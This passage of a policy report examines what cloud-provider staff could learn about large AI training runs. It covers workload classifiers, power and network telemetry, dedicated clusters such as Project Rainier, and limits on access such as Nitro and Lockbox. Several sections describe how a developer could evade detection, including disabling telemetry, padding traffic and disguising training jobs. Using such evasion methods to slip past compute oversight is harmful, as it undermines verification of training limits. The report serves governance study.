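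SkeletonHunter still stores the measurements behind its alerts in a log service, indexed by job, container, network card and switch. Someone with access could look up the history of a single job. Engineers reviewed the system's detections by hand for the 2025 paper, and they still check settings manually when it can't locate a fault. The people most likely to recognise a large training run are therefore those who build the diagnostic tools and those who handle the hardest faults, and both groups may be small.

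Automation is reducing the need for engineers to diagnose failures by hand. In the early days of Aegis, engineers read logs from computers and switches to diagnose hundreds of failures. By August 2024, Aegis could diagnose almost all failures of the in-house team's jobs while the jobs were running, and jobs could usually recover without human help. *EROICA*, a 2026 paper by Guan, Yin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Aegis, reports 97.5% success on difficult performance problems.

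Elsewhere, engineers still do more of the work. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for clusters of over 10,000 GPUs that detects faults but still needs people to confirm the cause. Its developers are testing AI agents for this step, and early experience suggests that these can cut the average diagnosis from tens of minutes to a few minutes. Yang and Deng's *TSGuard* (2025) describes a slower process, in which customers report problems and the provider's staff often take several days to resolve them. It proposes giving customers an automated system that finds the cause immediately. Alibaba Cloud already offers a similar tool and recommends it for finding slow machines in large training jobs (*GPU diagnosis*). So providers are collecting better records of training runs, while fewer of their employees need to look at them.

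### Providers that publish less

The method doesn't depend on anything unique to Alibaba Cloud. Any training job that divides its work in the usual way produces similar bursts, and Jiang and colleagues write that most providers of training platforms already monitor their network switches. They do so because network faults are expensive. Some providers may not analyse the records as thoroughly as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei do.

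Publications from two US providers show that they collect similar data. Google Cloud's CoMMA tool records how chips communicate during a job, including how long their exchanges take. Some of Google's standard software packages for AI machines turn it on automatically, and other Google services can use the results. CoreWeave continuously measures the speed and size of exchanges in live training jobs. As of November 2026, its dashboards have separate panels for different sizes of chip group, such as those for tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. They also show how many 8-bit operations a second the job is performing. Anyone who could open the dashboards would see directly much of what SkeletonHunter has to infer.

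CoreWeave designed these dashboards for its customers, and its guide doesn't specify which CoreWeave employees can use them. Customers of both companies can also turn off the data collection. A developer with something to hide could do so without raising much suspicion, since privacy is an ordinary reason to refuse. The provider could still observe traffic at its switches, which carry data between machines regardless of the customer's software. To hide the pattern there, the developer would have to change how the job communicates, for example by sending meaningless data between bursts, which would probably slow training.

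## Automatic sorting of workloads: the MIT Supercloud experiments

A large provider runs too many jobs for its staff to study the telemetry of each one, but software can do the first sorting. Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running, such as training a model or serving one, without reading customer content. Researchers usually give a program measurements from jobs whose type they already know. The program learns which patterns go with which type, and the researchers then test it on measurements it hasn't processed. Many researchers use a random forest, in which hundreds of simple decision trees each vote on the answer.

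### The experiments of 2022

The best-known early experiments used the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) made the cluster's monitoring logs public. To get labelled examples, Tang, Chen and colleagues ran common neural networks on the cluster and recorded by hand which network each job used (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). The 3,430 labelled jobs covered ten families of models for images, language and graphs, or 26 classes when variants of different sizes are counted separately.

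The classifiers received one minute of readings from seven sensors on each GPU. These covered how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was free and in use, two temperatures, and power draw. Tang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 80% of the records and tested them on the other 20%. The best classifier, a random forest, identified the right class 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. The best result using the first minute was 83%, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

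Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) improved on this in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by summarising the whole job. They divided each record into 100 or 1,000 windows and calculated the average or the variability of the readings in each window. Accuracy rose to at least 95%, from 90% for the best method that used a single short stretch of the record.

Heim and colleagues cite the 95% figure as evidence that cloud providers could classify workloads. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because all the labelled jobs were training jobs. The classifiers learned to tell network designs apart, but the experiments didn't test whether they could tell training from serving.

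The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 records, or nearly six per job. GPUs that train the same model together behave alike. Weiss and colleagues split the records into training and test sets at random within each class and don't mention keeping a job's records together, so the classifier may have been tested on records from the same jobs it was trained on.

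### Power draw alone

Some researchers have tried to identify programs from electricity use alone. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) reports experiments from 2015 to 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. One sensor measured the current flowing to a rack of 36 computers while they ran 12 scientific test programs. The computers had ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The method could recognise particular programs with a precision of up to 97% (the share of its identifications that were right) and a recall of 95% (the share of a program's runs that it found). The aim was to catch people misusing research computers, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

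Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) applied the idea to AI in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. Power dips because this step moves a lot of data but involves little calculation.

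Every training recording in that test contained at least one update. If rounds lasted 30 seconds, like Alibaba Cloud's, many five-second recordings would contain no update. The published accuracy doesn't cover such recordings, though a provider could avoid them by recording for longer.

### Training or serving

A provider may be able to detect training without a special probe. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, taken once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, of which 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work such as scientific simulations and video processing. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training runs and mistook 3.06% of the runs that were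 not training for training.

The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each GPU model out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Accuracy on undisguised jobs was above 99% for every model. A simpler rule based only on the ratio of calculation to memory traffic would have mistaken many other jobs for training. They tried 286 ways of running such jobs, mostly finished models, on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio fell within the range for training. The classifier therefore needs data on how the readings change over time.

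A customer may also try to disguise a job. Detection rates usually stayed high in tests of this, but fell to 43% for the hardest-to-detect disguise that Rahman and Tajdari tried. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

### Reinforcement learning

These studies treat training and serving as separate activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. Generating answers takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84% of the total time for a model learning to write code and 91% for one learning mathematics. With longer answers, the share rose above 95%.

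Power readings can be misleading during reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) found that when Olmo 3, an open language model, was trained this way, the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, close to their maximum. The chips updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent much of their time waiting for new answers. An engineer who expected training to use more power than serving would have mislabelled both groups.

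The generating chips accounted for about 69% of the chip-hours in Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs. If a treaty counted their work as part of training, a classifier that labelled it as serving would leave out those chip-hours. Some developers run generation and training on different machines. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of training machines and a larger group that generates answers.

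There are ways to tell this generating from ordinary serving. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the training software typically starts with a whole batch of tasks, while users' requests arrive unpredictably. The weights also change repeatedly during reinforcement learning, whereas those of a model in service usually stay the same for long periods. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring memory for such changes and expect the technique to take up to three years to develop. Such monitoring could identify the generating chips as well, since they receive new weights after each update. Customers might find it more intrusive than a power reading, though. Scher and Thiergart think number formats are a poor guide, because developers also train large models with low-precision numbers.

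Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Rahman and Tajdari list reinforcement learning among the jobs they tested, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the boundary between training and serving may become an unreliable basis for rules as the two become more alike.

### From test machines to frontier clusters

Heim and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the older results would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers in those older studies mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, which probably made the software and data more uniform than customers' would be. They also used few types of hardware. All the GPUs in the MIT experiments were Nvidia V100s, and that part of the cluster had only 448 of them.

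Rahman and Tajdari used more varied hardware, but never more than eight GPUs at once, while a frontier run needs tens of thousands. Their tests also left out serving a model to many users at once. This is a serious gap, because serving is the job a cloud provider would most often need to distinguish from training.

A classifier can fail even on the type of chip its developers used. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the same type of chip as theirs. One labelled every recording of a model reading users' prompts as training. The other made this mistake in only 2.4% of the recordings, but it completely missed a training run that shared the chip with serving. Kimpson's setup used a different sampling rate and ran a different model, and no one could have told from the classifiers beforehand which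 error to expect.

Evidence about whole data centres comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated facilities' total power use because operators keep real measurements private. They looked for the regular alternation between calculation and communication, and their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The simulation assumes about one cycle a second, so the method might need adjusting for cycles as long as Alibaba Cloud's. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that processing requests in bulk can produce a similar cycle.

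Larger jobs may be easier to classify in some respects. Chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns, and Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several GPUs. A provider can also watch a frontier run for months, which would average out random errors. But if a classifier misclassifies one customer's prompt processing as training, it will probably do so every day, and a hundred flags on that job would be little more evidence of training than one.

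Providers have an advantage over outside researchers because they can collect labelled examples on the clusters they rent out. Heim and colleagues recommend doing this, and their interviews suggest that providers often already use such measurements to understand workloads and improve their services. A provider's own classifier could well be more accurate than the published ones, but no public test shows how accurate.

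### How much one flag is worth

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs in a year, and 4 of them are big enough that an agreement requires a report. Suppose also that the classifier is right 95% of the time, both on jobs that must be reported and on those that need not be.

- Of the 4 reportable jobs, it flags 95%, or 3.8 on average.
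- Of the other 1,996 jobs, it wrongly flags 5%, or 99.8 on average.
- It therefore flags about 104 jobs, of which about 4 are reportable.

If an employee sees one flag and knows nothing else about the job, the chance that the job is reportable is about 1 in 27. Putting it at 95% would be the base-rate fallacy, which Copos and Peisert note is a problem in systems for spotting unusual network activity. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the chance would still be only about 1 in 16, and their classifier has an easier task, since it detects training of any size.

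An unflagged job is much less ambiguous than a flagged one. In the illustration, only about 1 in 9,500 unflagged jobs would be reportable, compared with 1 in 500 of all jobs. The classifier is therefore more useful for deciding which jobs to ignore than for accusing a customer.

Billing records can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose they show that 1,900 of the 2,000 jobs used too few chips, for too short a time, to reach the limit. The classifier then has to sort only the other 100, including the 4 reportable ones. The provider can remove some of the remaining false alarms by having customers declare what each job is for and checking their answers. The last row below assumes that these checks clear three-quarters of those false alarms and wrongly clear no reportable jobs.

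| Method | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged job is reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 3.8 | 99.8 | 4% |
| Classifier after a size filter | 3.8 | 4.8 | 44% |
| Size filter, classifier and checked declarations | 3.8 | 1.2 | 76% |

The improvement in the second row depends on the classifier staying 95% accurate on the largest jobs, which may be harder to tell apart. A size filter can also miss a run that a customer splits across several providers. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching such runs depends on each provider being able to classify its own jobs.

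Kimpson's main experiment tested one way of checking declarations. He recorded the current that an H200 drew during its declared work, then flagged anything that differed from that recording. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training he inserted into serving and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the experiment used a single chip running a very small model, and a customer with many models would need to declare and record far more kinds of work.

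The monitor also raised alarms for undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. An employee could treat a classifier's flag the same way, by checking how many chips the job used, for how long, and whether they were working together. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator, given the consequences of a false report. The 96% chance that a flag is wrong in the first row would be a strong reason for an employee to wait before going outside the company with only one flag as evidence.

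## Clusters reserved for one customer: Project Rainier and CoreWeave

Before the first job starts on a cluster built for a single customer, the provider's staff usually know whose jobs will run there and how large they could become. In a shared data centre, an employee may still have to find this out after a classifier flags a job. Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, is a well-documented example of a single-customer cluster. CoreWeave, a smaller GPU cloud that gets most of its revenue from a few customers with long contracts, has similar arrangements.

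### Project Rainier

Amazon gave details of Project Rainier in December 2024. SiliconANGLE's *AWS details Project Rainier AI compute cluster* (2024) described a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips to support Anthropic's development work. On the same day, outside analysts Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) wrote in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* that Amazon was deploying 400,000 of the chips for Anthropic.

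On October 29, 2025, Amazon announced that the cluster was running with nearly 500,000 chips, the news site PPC Land reported. Amazon said this was more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models. In April 2026, Anthropic said it used over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, its family of models. That total may include chips outside Rainier.

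The cluster spans several data centres in the United States. At the site in St. Joseph County, Indiana, Amazon was running seven data centres and planned 30 buildings on 1,200 acres, according to Converge Digest. Construction created nearly 9,000 jobs, and the site will support 1,000 permanent ones. Given the publicity, most of these workers probably know whose models run there, though few would need to know anything about a particular training run.

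Staff can learn more from the network than from the buildings. Amazon groups the chips into units of 64, which it calls UltraServers, and joins the chips inside each unit with fast blue cables. A second network, with yellow cables, connects the units within and between data centres. A technician who installs yellow cables between two buildings can tell that Amazon wants their chips to be able to work on one job, but the cables don't show whether Anthropic ever runs such a job.

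Staff with an equipment list would also know the cluster's size more accurately than readers of Amazon's website. Amazon mentions tens of thousands of UltraServers there, but half a million chips would fill only about 7,800.

There is good evidence that Anthropic is Rainier's main user, but less evidence that it is the only one. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest up to $25B in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon built Rainier to host Anthropic's internal work. Amazon's account names Anthropic as the user but doesn't describe the cluster as exclusive. An operator would still need to check that a given group of machines was Anthropic's, but would have far fewer possible users to consider than in a shared data centre.

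### What staff learn before a run starts

A customer ordering a cluster has to agree on the number of chips and the delivery dates with the provider in advance, and network engineers need to know how many of the chips must be able to work together. Outside analysts estimated Rainier's size almost eleven months before Amazon announced that it was running, so some Amazon employees presumably had a better figure even earlier.

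Finance staff also learn about the order, because the contract ties money to capacity. Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), an analysis of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in further financing, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity.

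The published agreements black out the capacity levels that release Amazon's money, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Someone at Amazon has to know those levels to decide when the next $5 billion is available, so at least a few finance and planning staff probably know how much capacity the two companies expect at each stage.

An employee who processed Anthropic's payments could also see roughly when the new chips became available. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic pays only as its providers hand over the capacity. Training might begin the week the chips become available or months later, or Anthropic might use them to serve an existing model.

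The size of the order sets an upper limit on the size of a run. Data Center Frontier's *Amazon's Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* gives each UltraServer a peak speed of about 332 × 10^15 operations a second:

- 500,000 chips ÷ 64 = about 7,800 UltraServers
- 7,800 × 332 × 10^15 = about 2.6 × 10^21 operations a second
- 2.6 × 10^21 × 7,776,000 seconds = about 2 × 10^28 operations in 90 days

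No real run would come close to this, because the peak applies to 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero, which ordinary training seldom allows. But even at a twentieth of that speed, the cluster would perform about 10^27 operations in 90 days and pass 10^26 in about nine days.

Knowing the size of a dedicated cluster therefore helps most when the cluster is too small for a frontier run. An Amazon employee can tell from Rainier's size only that Anthropic could easily exceed a limit of 10^26 operations, and anyone can work that out from Amazon's website.

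The public record is less complete for other clusters, so staff have a bigger advantage over outsiders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), a financial newsletter article, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

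Published accounts disagree about which clusters Anthropic rents from SpaceX, even though the deal is well publicised. SpaceX has disclosed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes this as payment for exclusive use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 GPUs, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes it as covering two clusters. An employee who assigned the machines would know which description was right.

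Staff know less about a customer's future use when the customer can leave early. Zinner reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI extend into 2029, but either company can cancel them with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. A planner at SpaceXAI therefore can't assume Anthropic will still be using the chips in 2028. Anthropic can end its contract with Amazon only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

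### Joint work on chips and software

Amazon and Anthropic also cooperate on engineering. In late 2024, Anthropic announced that it would help Amazon improve the Trainium chips, according to SiliconANGLE. *Project Rainier*, from gentic.news, reports that Anthropic's engineers use Amazon's Neuron software to write kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a chip. gentic.news is a weaker source, but its report is plausible because developers often tune kernels for a new type of chip.

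Amazon's chip designers could learn a good deal from this work. To make a slow calculation faster, they would need to know roughly what it is, how large it is and which number format it uses. From many such requests, they might infer roughly how Anthropic designs its models. But none of these sources describes what Anthropic shows the designers, and Anthropic could send simplified test programs instead of its own code.

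Amazon says it has visibility "across the entire stack". It is referring to the chips, software and servers it makes, and it doesn't claim to read what a customer runs on them. A chip designer might know which calculations Anthropic wants to speed up without looking at the cluster in Indiana.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements, which could inform their competitive strategies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has used such information. But it does suggest that Anthropic expects its suppliers to learn more than the number of chips they bill it for.

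### CoreWeave's contracts

CoreWeave's large customers specify the type of chip in their long take-or-pay contracts, which is why CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs. A contract begins either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the agreed capacity, so staff have to track each large order. They would also know about delays, such as those CoreWeave announced in November 2025 after one of its data centre developers fell behind.

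CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from very few customers. Three accounted for 73% of it in 2023. In 2024, Microsoft accounted for 62% and one other customer for 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's share rose to 67% in 2025, when no other customer reached 10%.

New contracts are making CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft. In September 2025, OpenAI committed to pay up to about $6.5 billion by May 2031, and Meta up to about $14.2 billion by December 2031. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of the revenue CoreWeave expected from signed contracts, but by the end of the year none accounted for more than 35%. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports that this expected revenue has since grown to about $132.5 billion.

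CoreWeave has so few large customers that an engineer who maintains thousands of chips for Meta or OpenAI probably knows which company is using them. The chips Microsoft rents are the exception, because Microsoft may rent them on to a developer whose name CoreWeave's engineers never learn.

### CoreWeave's monitoring and support

CoreWeave's Mission Control software looks for failing machines, keeps an audit history of activity, and can send its measurements to a customer's security systems. When it detects a fault, it starts an automatic repair or passes the problem to CoreWeave's experts.

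One feature detects stragglers, which are chips that work more slowly than the others in a job and hold them back. To find them, the software has to compare chips that are doing the same work, so it probably has some record of which chips belong together. That record would help staff tell one large job from several small ones.

CoreWeave also offers a version of Slurm, a program that queues researchers' jobs and assigns machines to them. Slurm can record when each job starts and ends and which machines it uses. Such a record could help distinguish one large run from several smaller ones run one after another, which billing data can't do. But researchers choose the names of their jobs, and a single training run may appear as dozens of jobs if it keeps failing and restarting. CoreWeave describes the program as a tool for customers, and its staff may not be allowed to read the records even though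 the program runs on CoreWeave's machines.

Some of CoreWeave's products are more closely tied to the training itself. In 2025, it bought Weights & Biases, whose software lets developers record and compare their training experiments. CoreWeave promotes the combination as a way to connect hardware faults with changes in a model's performance. It also launched a reinforcement learning service, for which it manages the machines. Because the service is for training, the staff who run it know that its users are training models. A frontier developer might well use neither product and keep its experiment records on its own systems.

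CoreWeave says its support engineers help customers to "troubleshoot issues and optimize performance". Troubleshooting may require only an error message and a replacement part, but to make a job run faster, an engineer needs to understand how it divides its work, how much memory it uses and where the chips wait for one another. After a week of this work, an engineer would probably know whether the job was training a model or serving one, and might know the model's approximate size.

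However, CoreWeave's annual report is partly advertising, and it describes the support on offer without showing how much of it a particular customer uses. A large developer with its own infrastructure team may ask for little beyond repairs, while a start-up may want help with the whole training run.

### Providers that hand over bare machines

Renting bare metal can limit what a provider sees, but CoreWeave still manages the service that organises its bare-metal machines into a cluster and checks their health. It also uses separate processors to handle networking and keep customers' work apart. In principle, such a processor could measure traffic without help from the customer's software.

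What staff can see therefore depends more on who manages the software running on the machine than on whether the service is called "bare metal". A more hands-off provider would supply only working hardware, power and a network connection. Its staff would notice when a machine stopped responding, but they would have to ask the customer what it had been doing.

Anthropic Direct, a plan for data centres that Anthropic will largely control, may go further. Forlini reports that Anthropic's partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the facilities, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest. If Anthropic runs the network and monitoring software itself, the partners' employees may see little more than deliveries, power use and visitors. Forlini doesn't say who will run the network and monitoring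 software, or who will replace failed chips.

The next table compares these arrangements with a shared cluster. The entries on managed clusters draw on CoreWeave's product descriptions, and those on bare machines are mostly inference.

| What staff might want to know | Shared cluster | Bare machines for one customer | Managed cluster for one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips | Sales and billing staff know, but operators may not | Most staff on site probably know | Most staff on site probably know |
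| How large a run could be | Someone has to add up the customer's rentals | The number of chips gives an upper limit | The number of chips gives an upper limit |
| Whether the chips are busy | Power and chip readings | Power readings | Power and chip readings |
| Which chips work together | Network records | Network records, if the provider runs the network | Network records, and possibly job records |
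| What the job is | Staff have to infer it | Staff can rarely tell | Staff may learn it from support requests |

Under either arrangement, a dedicated cluster therefore makes it easier for staff to establish who the customer is and how large a run could be. Staff may learn more about other aspects of a run from a shared cluster with good monitoring than from a dedicated one that the customer manages alone.

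### Which job is running

An employee who knows the customer is Anthropic and sees half a million Trainium2 chips running at high load still can't conclude that they are training a single model. Amazon says it designed Trainium2 specifically to train AI systems, but Anthropic also uses the chips to serve Claude. The chips might be used to answer users' questions, train several small models, or do both in different buildings.

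Anthropic can also change the mix of work on Rainier without consulting Amazon. According to Forlini, it has built software that assigns work to different types of chip across all the clouds it uses. If Rainier's traffic changed suddenly, an Amazon engineer might think a training run had finished when Anthropic had only moved it to another provider's chips.

The dedicated cluster still makes this evidence easier to interpret, because a change in total power use comes from one customer's work or from a fault, whereas in a shared data centre it may come from any of hundreds of customers. Staff who have watched the same cluster for a year should also be better at recognising something new, such as traffic between two buildings that used to work separately. That traffic might come from a larger training run or from a new way of serving models.

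### Whether staff would speak

The employees who know most about a dedicated cluster work for companies that could lose a lot if the cluster's customer gets into trouble. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon's agreements cap its stake at 12%, although it can waive the cap. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold shares without ordinary voting rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon would lose money if a scandal reduced Anthropic's value, but its shares may give it little formal power to make Anthropic change course.

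CoreWeave would find it much harder to replace a large customer than Amazon would, because Amazon has many other sources of income. CoreWeave warns investors that losing a large customer would damage its business. It borrows against customers' contracts, and customers now help to fund it. Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.1 billion in advance and that CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. It also pays its employees partly in shares, so an engineer who exposed a major customer could risk both her job and her savings.

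These figures show what the companies have at stake, but it is only an inference that employees would keep quiet as a result. Some people report wrongdoing even when doing so harms them greatly, and many never think about their employer's largest contract. Working on a small team may deter employees more immediately, because if only six engineers know that a cluster's traffic changed in March, the company can quickly work out which of them told an inspector.

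Long contracts might make a provider less worried about losing revenue if the truth about a customer's training run came out. A customer that has to pay whether or not it uses the chips would, on the face of it, still owe the money if an inspectorate stopped the run, unless the contract made an exception. But the customer might no longer be able to afford it. A leak could also give the customer grounds to claim that the provider had breached confidentiality, and a serious breach is one of the few ways out of such a contract.

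Commercial rivalry could instead encourage reporting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic as well as supplying it, so some of their employees might be glad to see it caught. An inspectorate that received a tip from one of them would have to consider that motive, and would want delivery records or network logs it could check without relying on the employee's word.

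## Limits on looking: contracts, encryption and access logs

An Amazon employee who suspected a customer of exceeding a limit on training couldn't log in to the customer's machines to check, because Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its servers without a way for staff to do so. Other providers restrict their staff through customer approvals, encryption and contracts. These controls mainly protect customer content and do much less to hide how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how heavily.

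### The AWS Nitro System

Most computers have an administrator account that can open anything on the machine, so a technician fixing a fault could also read a customer's files. AWS removed that possibility with the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath many of its rented machines, which it launched in 2017.

In a Nitro server, the customer's software runs on the main board. Physically separate devices called Nitro Cards handle the network, the storage and the commands that manage the machine, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. A small program called a hypervisor separates different customers' virtual machines. Wilson, a senior AWS engineer, says in the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026) that this hypervisor has no command line or remote login.

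AWS staff who maintain a server send it commands from a limited set. AWS says that it authenticates, authorises, logs and audits these commands, and that none of them can return customer data, even to the operators with the highest privileges. While in service, Nitro components never start outbound communication and only return results in response to commands, as AWS's *Passive communications design* explains. An engineer who wanted a measurement that no existing command provides would probably need colleagues to build and approve a new command.

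This design makes some repairs harder. In rare cases, engineers can't find a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs, and AWS has to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS does this only at the customer's request, but staff might learn a good deal about the training job in the process.

AWS says that none of its employees can reach data that customers send to GPUs or Trainium chips on Nitro machines (AWSInsider, 2024). This protection therefore probably covers the Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier.

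Most of the evidence for this comes from AWS. In 2023, the security firm NCC Group reviewed specific AWS claims about the design of the maintenance commands and about how the company develops and deploys the software behind them. According to Wilson, NCC Group affirmed all of these claims. In 2026, AWS added a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. The proof is strong evidence about the code, but it can't show that every server runs that code.

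AWS has also written the restriction into its customer contracts. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reproduces the clause, under which AWS staff have no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify content on a Nitro machine. A secret means of access would therefore breach the contract.

### What Nitro leaves visible

The AWS Service Terms of May 2026 exclude from customers' content the names of rented resources, the labels customers attach to them, and the rules about who may use them. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of these fields. A developer that labelled 5,000 machines "pretraining" would reveal their purpose in a field that the protections for content don't cover, though a careful developer would use a code name.

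Usage data is also outside it. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, collects figures on processor utilisation, data transfer and disk activity for the services a customer monitors, and AWS may use these figures to improve its products. The terms mention ordinary processors but not AI chips, so AWS may learn little from the figures about how heavily a training job is using its chips.

AWS promises not to use data about an identifiable account to compete with that customer's products. This partly addresses the concern in Anthropic's prospectus that its suppliers could gain insight into its business. But the promise restricts how AWS uses the usage data, and an engineer could study the same data to improve the network without breaking it.

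Other measurements don't require access to the customer's machine. The Nitro Cards and network switches need each transfer's destination to route it, and the building's meters record power. AWS's public description of Nitro covers access to content, so it doesn't show which employees can look up these measurements for a named customer.

### Approval and logging at other providers

Microsoft lets its engineers reach customer data in some cases, but gives the customer a say. Its Customer Lockbox covered 42 Azure services in June 2026, according to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026). They include virtual machines, which a developer could use for training. Microsoft describes a typical request as follows:

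1. The customer reports a problem that it can't fix.
2. A support engineer tries to solve it with standard tools and the data that the service generates.
3. If that fails, the engineer asks for temporary extra permissions. An automatic system checks the request, and a manager may have to approve it.
4. If the engineer needs customer data, the customer receives a request and has four days to approve or deny it. Without an answer, the request expires.
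5. If the customer approves, the engineer gets access for a stated period, and a log that the customer can read records the approval.

The second step matters most for an employee who might become a witness, because looking at service-generated data doesn't require the customer's permission. Lockbox protects the customer's files, but an engineer may be able to tell from ordinary diagnostics that a large cluster has been busy for weeks.

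An employee who suspected a customer would have to ask that customer for permission to look further. The customer's approver can also open the support ticket behind a request, so an invented reason would be easy to spot.

Microsoft doesn't send a Lockbox request in an emergency, during a security or abuse investigation, or when a government makes a legal demand. The company can therefore investigate a customer it suspects of abuse without warning them, but an individual engineer can't skip the request just by declaring an investigation. Customers also have to switch Lockbox on. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Lockbox has no licensing requirement and that customers have to check the logs themselves.

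Google Cloud offers a log called Access Transparency, which shows customers when Google staff have accessed their content. Google's contract is more open to interpretation than its competitors' contracts. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), the contract allows Google to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services and to give technical support. It also requires Google to follow its own security measures, which include encryption.

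CoreWeave's Mission Control software may let an engineer see more, but the company's insider-threat team could still ask why she looked.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Providers routinely encrypt data in storage and as it moves between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt the data to calculate with it. Confidential computing protects data during that stage too. AWS defines it as using special hardware and firmware to shield a customer's code and data during processing, above all from the cloud operator. AWS also acknowledges that companies use the term for very different technologies.

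AWS applies the term "confidential computing" to Nitro, which protects data by giving staff no route to it. Other versions keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected part of the hardware, so a technician who copied the memory would get unreadable data. Before sending its decryption keys, the customer can request a signed statement from the hardware of what software is running, a step called attestation. The customer still has to trust the company that made the chip.

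For AI training, the protected area must include the AI chips, because the model's weights and the training data pass through them. In a large cluster, the connections between the chips also need encryption. Google promotes its confidential computing service for AI work, and Lu writes that the service's hardware encryption prevents Google from accessing data during processing.

The technology hides content well, but most of the evidence in the earlier sections doesn't depend on content. The next table gives the likely effect on each kind of evidence. Most entries are inferences from how the measurements work.

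| Evidence | Available under confidential computing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Yes | The provider allocates the chips and bills for them |
| Power draw | Yes | Meters are outside the protected hardware |
| Size and timing of transfers between machines | Mostly | Switches still have to deliver the encrypted data |
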